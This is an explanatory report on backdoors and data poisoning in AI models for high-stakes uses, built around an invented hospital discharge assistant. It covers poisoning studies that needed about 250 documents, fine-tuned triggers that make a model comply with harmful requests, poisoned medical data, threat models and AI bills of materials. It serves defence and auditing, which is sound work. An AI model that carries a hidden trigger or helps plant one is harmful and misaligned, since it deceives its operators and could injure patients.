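# Checking training data and supply chains for backdoors in AI models used in high-stakes settings

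## What a backdoor is and how it gets into a model

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, phrase or date. On every other input the model works normally, so its users have no reason to suspect anything. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, gives the example of a fraud detector that lets transactions through if they are for one specific amount. Backdoors matter most where a single wrong output can do serious damage, as in health care, finance, defence and critical infrastructure.

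The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which researchers at New York University built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed-limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. When they retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, the backdoor partly survived, and accuracy dropped by an average of 25% when the trigger was in the picture.

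Language models are open to the same attack because they depend on data and partly trained models from third parties, according to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute's vocabulary for the field, that the trigger must be rare in normal use. A common trigger would harm the model's everyday performance and make its users suspicious.

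### How a large model is made

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. There can be billions of them. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training gradually adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token.

Developers start by gathering web pages, books, computer code and scientific articles, then filter them and remove duplicates. They use this material for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For example, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 5.93 trillion tokens. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 38,000 years to read them all.

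An outsider can poison the data at this point without breaking into anything, by publishing text where a developer's software will collect it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever takes over one of those addresses controls what later downloads from it contain. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that a large volume of data can dilute a trigger but also makes it infeasible to check everything by hand. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, so dilution protects less than it might seem to.

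Many developers then train the model further on a smaller, better dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which includes synthetic mathematical text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that if one model's synthetic text is used to train another and nobody records where it came from, errors and the remains of an attack can reinforce themselves.

Post-training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. It usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, in this case example requests with good answers. Developers may also ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred kind. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of its total. These stages may involve many people, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, so more people have a chance to add poisoned data. *Security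 in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a line of work in which poisoning a single instruction dataset affected more than ten tasks that the dataset did not cover, and the backdoor stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other data.

The developer then packages the weights with the other files needed to run them, such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Some developers keep the weights and sell access over the internet. Others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Another company can take that model as its base model, fine-tune it for a task and build a product around it. At each handover, a supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems, could pass on altered weights. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a malicious adapter, a small file of extra weights that a user loads on top of a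 model, can also change the model's behaviour without altering the base weights.

A backdoor can also get in after deployment, because vendors send updates and some systems keep training on data from their own use. The table lists who could plant a backdoor at each stage.

| Stage | Outsider | Supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and pretraining | Publishes poisoned text where developers will collect it | Sells or shares a poisoned dataset | Alters stored data or the training run |
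| Post-training | Sends poisoned examples through an open feedback channel | Delivers poisoned examples or ratings under contract | Changes the examples or the training settings |
| Release and download | Breaks into a repository, or uploads an altered copy | Releases a model that already has a backdoor | Replaces the weights before release |
| Fine-tuning for a task | Tampers with records that later become examples | Provides a poisoned base model or poisoned examples | Adds examples, or edits the weights directly |
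| Deployment and updates | Feeds in data that the operator will train on later | Ships an altered update | Swaps the model or an adapter |

One organisation rarely controls everything in all five rows. Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations often collect the data for a generative model, train it, deploy it and write its applications, and that this is more common than with older predictive models.

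### Data poisoning, model poisoning and their neighbours

A backdoor can get into a model by two main routes. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately inserts or changes training data to alter how the resulting model behaves. In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a pre-trained model or component that others then build on. The two routes can combine. If a base model learns a backdoor from poisoned web pages, everyone who fine-tunes that model inherits the backdoor, even if the base model's developer acted in good faith. *On the Privacy of LLMs* treats data poisoning as the most practical attack because it requires control of only a small fraction of the data.

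Data poisoning leaves poisoned examples in a dataset, where an auditor with access might find them. But even the most careful audit of the training data would miss a backdoor that someone added by editing the weights directly.

OWASP distinguishes backdoors from sabotage, in which data poisoning makes a model fail on ordinary inputs. Its example is the camera system of an autonomous missile. An attacker sabotages the system by adding pictures of houses to the training set and labeling them as fighter planes. A good test set may well reveal the fault, because houses are common. To create a backdoor instead, the attacker poisons only pictures of houses with white crosses on their doors. The test set will probably contain no such pictures, and the attacker can trigger the error later by painting white crosses on doors.

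Three other problems look similar and call for different remedies.

Poor data quality is the most common of them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish passive contamination, such as outdated facts or biased sources that get in by accident, from active poisoning, where an attacker chooses text to cause a later behaviour. Suppose a hospital's old records contain a dose that doctors no longer recommend. A model that learns from them may repeat the dose for any patient, without a trigger. Nobody planted the error, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching it. OWASP places accidental false data outside the scope of security. That is a reasonable definition, but an auditor who finds a wrong example often cannot tell whether someone put it there on purpose.

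Prompt injection happens while the model is in use. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. For example, a referral letter might contain an instruction for an AI assistant to leave out a warning. The model's weights do not change, so removing the letter ends the effect, whereas a backdoor stays in the weights whatever documents the hospital removes. The two can also work together. A document can carry the backdoor's trigger, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes combinations of backdoor and prompt injection that make AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) leak private data.

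Malicious software in a model file attacks the computer that loads the file. Python's "pickle" format, a common way of saving models, allows a file to contain code that runs on loading. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists this as a risk separate from data poisoning. Security teams have tools that scan files for such code, but a file that passes the scan can still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor is a pattern in the model's weights rather than code. Vassilev and colleagues write that scanning in general helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model takes new methods.

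### An invented case: a hospital group buys an assistant

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group buys an assistant that drafts discharge instructions, which tell patients going home which medicines to take, which symptoms to watch for and when to come back. The vendor built the assistant by downloading an open-weight base model and fine-tuning it on 80,000 examples, each of which pairs notes on a patient with a good set of instructions.

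| Source of the examples | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 60,000 | 75% |
| A labelling contractor, whose staff write and correct examples | 15,000 | 18.75% |
| Another AI model | 5,000 | 6.25% |

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the vendor is the provider and the hospital group is the deployer. According to the definitions reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If the hospital group had commissioned the assistant and put it into service under its own name, it would be a provider. The developer of the base model may also be a provider, since the definition covers general-purpose AI models, including those offered free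 of charge.

A backdoor could have entered through any part of this product. The vendor used an existing base model and has probably never seen the data it was trained on. Testing the base model before fine-tuning would not rule out a backdoor, because *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists attacks in which the backdoor emerges only after the user has fine-tuned the model.

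Staff at the hospitals or the vendor can alter the hospital records, even though these may seem the safest of the three sources. OWASP notes that insiders are well placed to carry out several kinds of data poisoning. People hired by neither the vendor nor the hospital group handled the contractor's 15,000 examples. The 5,000 machine-written examples are only as trustworthy as the model that wrote them, which had its own supply chain.

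Clinical language models can also be backdoored. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a method for doing this, BadCLM, and applies it to four such models and MIMIC-III, a public set of hospital data.

The hospital group sees little of this. It receives a working product and whatever documents the vendor chooses to send. The only check it can do on its own is to test the assistant before accepting it.

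### Why an acceptance test misses a backdoor

An acceptance test measures how well a product does on cases like those the buyer expects. The hospital group might feed the assistant notes from past patients and have clinicians grade the drafts. Gu and colleagues assumed such a buyer, who does not fully trust the supplier, keeps some test data private and accepts the model only if its accuracy on that data reaches a set target. The attacker knows that a poor score means rejection, so they design the model to perform well on ordinary cases. They do not need access to the buyer's test data, because the model only has to do well on inputs without the trigger.

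To fail the model, the test would have to contain the trigger, and simple arithmetic shows how unlikely that is. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or 10⁵, and a trigger of three tokens in a fixed order. Each position can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so the number of possible triggers is

10⁵ × 10⁵ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁵,

a million billion. If the hospital group runs a million test prompts and each one tries a single random sequence, the chance of hitting the right one is 10⁶ divided by 10¹⁵, or one in a billion.

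Real prompts are longer than three tokens, which helps a little. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token sequences, so a million such prompts contain about a billion, and the chance that one of those sequences is the trigger rises to one in a million. A tester who ran a thousand of these prompts every second would need about 22 years to have an even chance of finding the trigger. Some models also have larger vocabularies. One of the open models in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which roughly doubles the number of possible triggers.

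The calculation treats every sequence as equally likely, but hospital notes repeat the same phrases. Testing a model on a million notes therefore covers far fewer different sequences than testing it on a million random prompts would. An attacker who picks a sequence that never occurs in medical writing makes the trigger even less likely to be found this way.

A trigger can be a string of odd tokens, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also mention triggers that lie in the grammar or meaning of a text. There is no fixed number of these to count. A trigger made of ordinary words might turn up in a test by chance, but if the trigger is a date next year, no test on the notes of past patients will include it.

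Even if a test happens to include the trigger, somebody has to notice that the output is wrong and recognize that the error is more than an ordinary mistake. If one draft in a million gives the wrong interval between doses, a reviewer will most likely correct it and attribute it to the ordinary unreliability of language models. Inspecting the model itself is also difficult. An expert can read the source code of ordinary software, but a model's weights, as OWASP puts it, "make no sense to the human eye". Tests designed to find triggers do not rely on the right input arriving by chance.

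## Deciding which attacks the checks must stop

No hospital or regulator can check for every possible backdoor, so someone has to decide which attacks the checks must stop. Security engineers record this decision in a threat model, which lists who might attack, what they could access and what they might want to achieve. Without one, a vendor might audit the wrong thing, for instance by reading all 80,000 of its fine-tuning examples when the backdoor is in the base model it downloaded.

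A sensible first step for the hospital group is to ask which wrong outputs could injure a patient, such as discharge instructions that leave out a warning sign or double a dose. It would then identify everyone who could plant such an error and which organisation could look for it. For instance, only the base model's developer can search the model's training data, unless the developer publishes that data.

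A regulator writes rules for many products at once, so it cannot know each one's supply chain. But it can require every provider to draw up a threat model, and it can specify which attackers the threat model must cover and how small an attack the checks should be able to find.

### Five possible attackers

| Attacker | Access | Check that could catch the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishing on the web | Text that a developer may collect, but none of the developer's systems | The developer's own filtering and searches of its pretraining data |
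| A data contractor | The examples or ratings it delivers | An audit of those examples, with a record of who wrote each one |
| A publisher of modified models | The weights of every copy it uploads | A comparison of the file's hash or digital signature with the original developer's |
| An insider at the vendor or hospital group | Stored data, training code or weights, depending on the job | Access logs, a second person's approval of each change, and a comparison of the weights with an approved copy |
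| The base model's own developer | The data, the training and the weights | Tests of the finished model that look for hidden behaviour |

A hash is a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. Either would expose a tampered copy of a base model uploaded under the original's name. Neither helps if the publisher openly offers a modified version, because its hash should differ from the original's. The vendor then needs a record of what the publisher changed and some reason to trust that record.

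Modified models are common in medicine. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* observes that researchers tend to share their models because pretraining is so expensive, and that clinical researchers often build on these shared models. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a finished model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 false facts, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

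The base model's developer is the hardest attacker to guard against because its signature on a backdoored model would be genuine and it produces its own training records. A buyer can test the finished model, or choose a developer that lets outsiders inspect its data and training. For each of the other four attackers, at least one organisation in the supply chain has both the access and a reason to check for backdoors.

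### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

The size of attack a check must detect depends on how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. An attack that large would be difficult to carry out and fairly easy to notice.

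In October 2025 researchers from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

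The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unlikely a sequence of words is, so it is high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

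The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model size with 250. The table gives the results at 250 documents for the usual amount of training text, with perplexity read from Anthropic's published curves.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of the tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 410 to 520 |
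| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 400 to 500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not protect it. With 500 poisoned documents, the four model sizes behaved even more alike.

The researchers then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They taught a half-trained copy to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. On eight standard benchmarks, a backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of a clean one. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

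A rule that sets its limit as a percentage would therefore give a false sense of safety. If a regulator let developers leave 0.01% of their pretraining data unchecked, the unchecked part of the largest model's data would have room for about 60 attacks of this size. Reading a random sample would not help much either. If that model's data came in documents of 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them, and an auditor who read 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned ones. A developer has to search the whole dataset by machine for something more specific than "unusual text", which is common on the web.

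### The same result in fine-tuning

The vendor does not control pretraining, but it does control fine-tuning, which the researchers also tested. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Even when they varied the amount of harmless data by a factor of 100, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. One model, fine-tuned on a dataset of 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those that did not.

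They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where they could not see how the training worked. That model needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests. When the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once there were between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number also depended on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the weights. Across the settings they tried with 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90.

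Ninety poisoned examples would make up 0.11% of the vendor's 80,000-example dataset and 0.6% of the 15,000 examples that the labelling contractor delivered, so one dishonest employee could plausibly write them all. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* mentions contractors as a possible source of poisoned data, but says researchers know less about how practical this would be than about poisoning web data.

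### How far the 250-document result reaches

The figure of 250 may not apply to every model or backdoor. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while the pretraining data for Olmo 3 is more than 20 times as large. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Earlier work found that making a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training was harder than making it produce gibberish. Removing one warning from the discharge instructions of certain patients is a more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish, so a backdoor that does this may need more examples.

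The researchers also did not run an attack from poisoned web text through to a finished product, but they did imitate one later stage by training backdoored models on examples of the correct behaviour. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia similar training brought it close to zero. Other experiments have produced backdoors that survive safety training in larger models, so a vendor should not count on later training to remove one.

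The attacker must also get the text into the dataset. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer. But it may not be very hard to do. The October 2025 paper cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

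Work from 2026 has not settled the question of scale. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that attacks on models that act as agents succeeded more often as the models grew from 600 million to 4 billion parameters, but the study lacked the budget to confirm this at the size of commercial models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) includes experiments with gibberish and with a switch from English to French, but it sets the amount of poison as a proportion of the tokens, so these do not repeat the 250-document experiment.

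For a regulator, the safest reading is that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model of moderate size, and that nobody has shown that larger models are safer. This rules out checks that work only when poisoned documents make up a noticeable share of the data, but it does not support a rule that fewer than 250 suspicious documents are acceptable.

### Poisoned medical data without a trigger

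Some attackers may not use a trigger. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published a study in *Nature Medicine*. They simulated an attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to PSNet's summary for a US health agency, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

The false information made up only 0.001% of the data, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the experiment. Harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them out rose by 4.8%, but the models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens. That is about six times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in the other study, but still so little that a developer could easily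 overlook it.

Alber and colleagues planted general misinformation rather than a triggered backdoor, so a hospital pharmacist who asked the model a list of questions about common medicines would have a reasonable chance of noticing it. The benchmark result is still bad news, because vendors often present benchmark scores as evidence of quality.

The team also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical facts and the relations between them. According to the review, the filter caught 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall), and its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was 85.7%.

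This kind of filter checks what the model writes, so it does not matter how the error got in or whether there was a trigger. It could catch a backdoor that made the hospital group's assistant recommend a dangerous combination of medicines, but it would probably miss one that deleted the instruction to return if a fever develops, because everything left in the letter would be true. The hospital group would need a second check for omissions, such as a list of warnings that must appear for each diagnosis.

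### What has happened outside laboratories

All of these attacks were experiments. People often mention three real-world cases alongside them, and each resembles a backdoor in some respects.

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company claims that he tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the alleged tampering as a deliberate attack on the infrastructure that trains ByteDance's language models.

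The amount of damage is disputed. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) puts it at $10 million in its headline. *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages* (South China Morning Post) reports that ByteDance rejected rumours that the disruption involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. The company also says the interference affected one research project and none of its official projects or other business.

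ByteDance alleges deliberate sabotage, but none of these reports describes a trigger or a hidden behaviour in a finished model. The case is still relevant to the threat model because someone who can disrupt a training run may also be able to change what the model learns. A junior employee can have that kind of access, and the same controls on changes to training code would help against both kinds of tampering.

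The second case looks more like a backdoor from the outside. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which reports its tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. Its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and added phrases about who the code was for, in 121 combinations. They ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 responses in total. Another language model graded the code. On 85 responses that a person had also graded, it classified code as vulnerable or not with 91% accuracy.

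With no added phrase, 19% of the code had vulnerabilities. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the two percentages give 43%. Each combination had 250 responses, so the difference is roughly 68 vulnerable programs against 48. That gap could be chance, especially with 121 combinations to compare. But CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, although these phrases were unrelated to the programming tasks.

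CrowdStrike showed that certain words make the model's code worse on average, but not that anyone intended this. The company says it lacks the information to establish the cause, and it thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have led it to associate those words with something negative, which then affected its programming. The effect is also much less regular than a typical backdoor's, since most of the code had no severe flaws even when the words were present.

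A buyer in a critical sector might care little whether a flaw was planned. An electricity company that gets worse code because of its location has a security problem either way. A threat model that covers only deliberate attacks could therefore lead a vendor to dismiss a finding like CrowdStrike's as out of scope. It would be better to require the vendor to report any input that reliably makes the output less safe, and to investigate intent afterwards.

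The third case concerns material that governments publish openly. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open dataset of web text, for Chinese state-coordinated news. They matched more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part, to articles that the state had scripted or promoted. This was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%.

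Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, and the rest had spread elsewhere on the internet. A developer that filtered out those websites would have kept nearly nine-tenths of the documents, so judging data by its web address alone can miss most of this text.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by giving Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, additional pretraining on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers cannot see what the commercial models trained on, and they acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive on its own. They argue that state control of the media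 best explains all six together.

The governments clearly meant to influence human readers, but Waight and colleagues believe the effect on language models has so far been unintentional. They write that the mechanism resembles data poisoning but "does not necessarily require intent". No one planted a trigger either. The language of the question affects the answer, but that is expected when a model learns each language from different texts. The researchers worry that states could use this route on purpose in future.

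None of these three cases is a confirmed backdoor, and none shows that a backdoor has harmed anyone in health care, finance, defence or critical infrastructure. This is only weak reassurance, because organisations that do not look for backdoors are unlikely to find them.

### Setting the scope for the hospital group's assistant

The hospital group has no record of past attacks, so it cannot estimate how likely each attacker is. It can still compare how much damage each attacker could do with how much work the checks would take. Comparing the base model's hash with the one its developer published takes minutes, so the vendor should do it however unlikely a tampered copy is.

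The fine-tuning data deserves the most effort. The vendor holds all 80,000 examples, and the experiments suggest that fewer than 100 poisoned ones might be enough to plant a backdoor. The hospital group could ask for an audit that can find 50 poisoned examples, or one in every 1,600. That number is a judgement rather than a safe limit, because some of the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments needed only 20. But it gives the vendor a definite target, and it lets the hospital group reject an audit that consists of reading a few dozen examples.

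The checks must also cover attacks by insiders, including those at the hospital group. The group would have to show the vendor which people could edit its records before the records left the hospital.

The checks mostly cannot stop an attack by the web publisher or the base model's developer. The vendor can ask the developer how it filtered its pretraining data and can test the model, but neither step would rule out a backdoor. The hospital group should record that this risk remains and who accepted it. It can then use the assistant in a way that limits the harm, for example by having a nurse check every draft against the patient's medication list and the required warnings before the patient goes home.

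## Recording where data and models came from

The vendor needs a provenance record, which lists the models and datasets in a product, where each one came from and who changed it. The vendor cannot compare a base model's hash with the original if nobody recorded which version it downloaded. It also cannot audit a contractor's examples if it mixed them with other examples and did not record their source. A provenance record in a structured format that software can read is an AI bill of materials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that people sometimes call this an "SBOM for AI", after the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in ordinary software.

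A record of where data and models came from may be most useful long after it is made, when someone finds a backdoor that the record could not reveal by itself. If researchers find a backdoor in version 2 of a popular base model next year, a hospital group with a good record can check within minutes whether its assistant uses that version, rather than having to ask every vendor and wait for answers.

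### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Italy's agency and Germany's BSI, which hosts the text online, led the work. The document expands on an outline in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The French agency ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), presents it as guidance on what organisations can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI.

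The document has 50 elements in seven clusters. The metadata cluster covers the record itself, including its author, its date and the tool that produced it. The system level properties cluster covers the whole product, such as its components and how data moves between them. Models and datasets each have their own cluster. The remaining three clusters are short and cover infrastructure, security properties (such as controls and known vulnerabilities) and performance indicators.

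Three parts of the models cluster matter most for backdoors. The model description should include the model's lineage, meaning the earlier model it was fine-tuned or otherwise made from. The hash identifies the exact file. The training properties should cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, although a link to the developer's documentation is enough. The producer element can name several companies, which suits a product like the assistant, where one company did the pretraining and another the fine-tuning.

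The datasets cluster has ten elements and applies to data from the model's whole life cycle, including test data. The table shows how the vendor might fill in these elements, using invented details, for the contractor's examples.

| Dataset element | Vendor's entry for the contractor's examples |
|---|---|
| Name | Discharge examples, contractor set |
| Description | Private dataset for fine-tuning |
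| Content | 15,000 pairs of patient notes and discharge instructions, as text |
| Identifier | The vendor's reference number for the delivery |
| Hash | Computed by the vendor on the day of delivery |
| Provenance | 40 writers at the contractor, March to June 2025, working from made-up patient notes; the vendor's nurses corrected 600 examples |
| Statistical properties | Number of examples for each diagnosis, and their average length |
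| Sensitivity | No real patients |
| Dependency relationship | The contractor's labelling software; no earlier dataset |
| Licence | The vendor owns the examples under its contract |

Provenance is the most useful of the ten for tracing an attack. The working group suggests recording which organisations contributed, how they collected the data, and how it was cleaned and labelled. A vendor could satisfy this by naming the contractor, but it would do better to keep a separate list of who wrote each example. If one of the 40 writers proved dishonest, the vendor could then reread about 375 examples instead of all 15,000.

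The minimum elements are voluntary. The working group states that they create no requirements, standards or legislation, though some countries may require the same information by law. An author can mark certain elements as unknown, such as the model's version if its producer does not give one, or the model's hash if the author does not have the file.

The working group gives no similar instruction for datasets, where gaps are most likely. A better rule comes from CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance for all software from the US cybersecurity agency and 17 partners. The author of an SBOM should state whether they don't know the missing information or are withholding it. A buyer may treat the record as incomplete if the author withholds something essential. The hospital group could ask for the same rule to cover every dataset.

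An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) can't replace a record of where the data and model came from, because CISA allows SBOMs to omit files that are not code. The vendor could follow that guidance and tell the hospital group nothing about training data.

The working group says even a full AI bill of materials is not sufficient by itself, and wants organisations to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This helps with a backdoor only after someone has reported it, because a scanner that compares the record with a list of known problems will miss anything not on the list.

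### The hospital group's record and its gap

The hospital group also needs an overview of the whole assistant. A short version might look like this, again with invented details.

| Component | Source | Changes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Version 2, from the developer's own download page, February 2026 | None since release, according to the hash | The pretraining data, which the developer does not disclose |
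| 60,000 examples from hospital records | The hospital group's records system, discharges from 2022 to 2024 | The vendor removed names and addresses | Edits that hospital staff made before the export |
| 15,000 examples from the contractor | 40 writers | The vendor's nurses corrected 600 | Nothing, if the contractor shares its list of writers |
| 5,000 examples from another AI model | A commercial model that the vendor used over the internet | The vendor's nurses deleted poor drafts | The model's exact version and its training data |
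| Finished assistant | The base model, fine-tuned on all 80,000 examples | The vendor's engineers, with dates | Nothing |

The hospital group can fill the gap in the second row from the access logs for its records system. To fill the gap in the first row, the vendor would have to ask the developer what data the base model was trained on, and the developer can refuse to answer.

Under CISA's rule, the vendor would mark the pretraining data as "unknown" because it is writing the record and does not know what the data was. If the developer wrote its own record, it would have to mark the same data as "withheld". The vendor's entry would be accurate, but it would not show whether the vendor had asked the developer. The hospital group should therefore request a copy of the vendor's question and the developer's reply. It can also read the summary of training content that EU law requires from many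 developers.

This gap is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of open models and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. The vendor could switch to a developer that publishes its data, such as a Swiss public consortium, mentioned by Mozilla, that released its model's weights, data and training code. The vendor would then have to repeat the fine-tuning and the clinical tests, possibly with a weaker model, and published data is not necessarily clean. But if someone later reports a suspicious phrase, anybody can search the data for it.

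Some ratings of data disclosure don't show that a model's original training data is secret. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) grades how fully models on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, disclose their training data. For a model made from another model, its annotators considered only the data that the second developer added. This is a sensible way to judge the second developer, but if the vendor published its 80,000 examples, the assistant would get credit for disclosure while the contents of its much larger pretraining dataset remained secret.

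### Choosing a format

CISA names two widely used formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX. Both first covered ordinary software and later added entries for models and datasets. The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, has published data provenance standards. These describe only datasets, so they could supplement a bill of materials but not replace it.

| What a buyer wants to know | CycloneDX | SPDX (version 3) | Data & Trust Alliance |
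|---|---|---|---|
| Which data trained which model | The model's entry lists its datasets, and each can have an entry of its own | A "trained on" link between the model and the dataset | Not covered |
| How someone collected the data | A free-text description | Separate fields for collection and preprocessing | A field for the method, such as web scraping |
| When the data originated | Free text | Dates for the dataset as a file | The range of dates in which the data arose |
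| Which earlier datasets it came from | A field for ancestors | Links between datasets | A link to the records of the source datasets |

SPDX describes how a dataset came about better than CycloneDX does, but CycloneDX already has tools that produce records for models automatically. A vendor could use either format for the whole product and attach the alliance's fields to each dataset. The dates are useful because if, for example, an attacker took over a website in May, a hospital group could rule out any dataset whose text all dates from before then.

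What the vendor records matters more than the format it uses. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for the checking tool sbomqs, represents a training dataset in CycloneDX as a component of type "data", but it puts the details of how a model was created in either the model card or a general-purpose field for extra properties. Two vendors could therefore record the same facts in different places, and software that compares their records might miss them.

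All of these formats describe a dataset as a unit, so the vendor would still need its separate list of writers.

### What even a complete record leaves out

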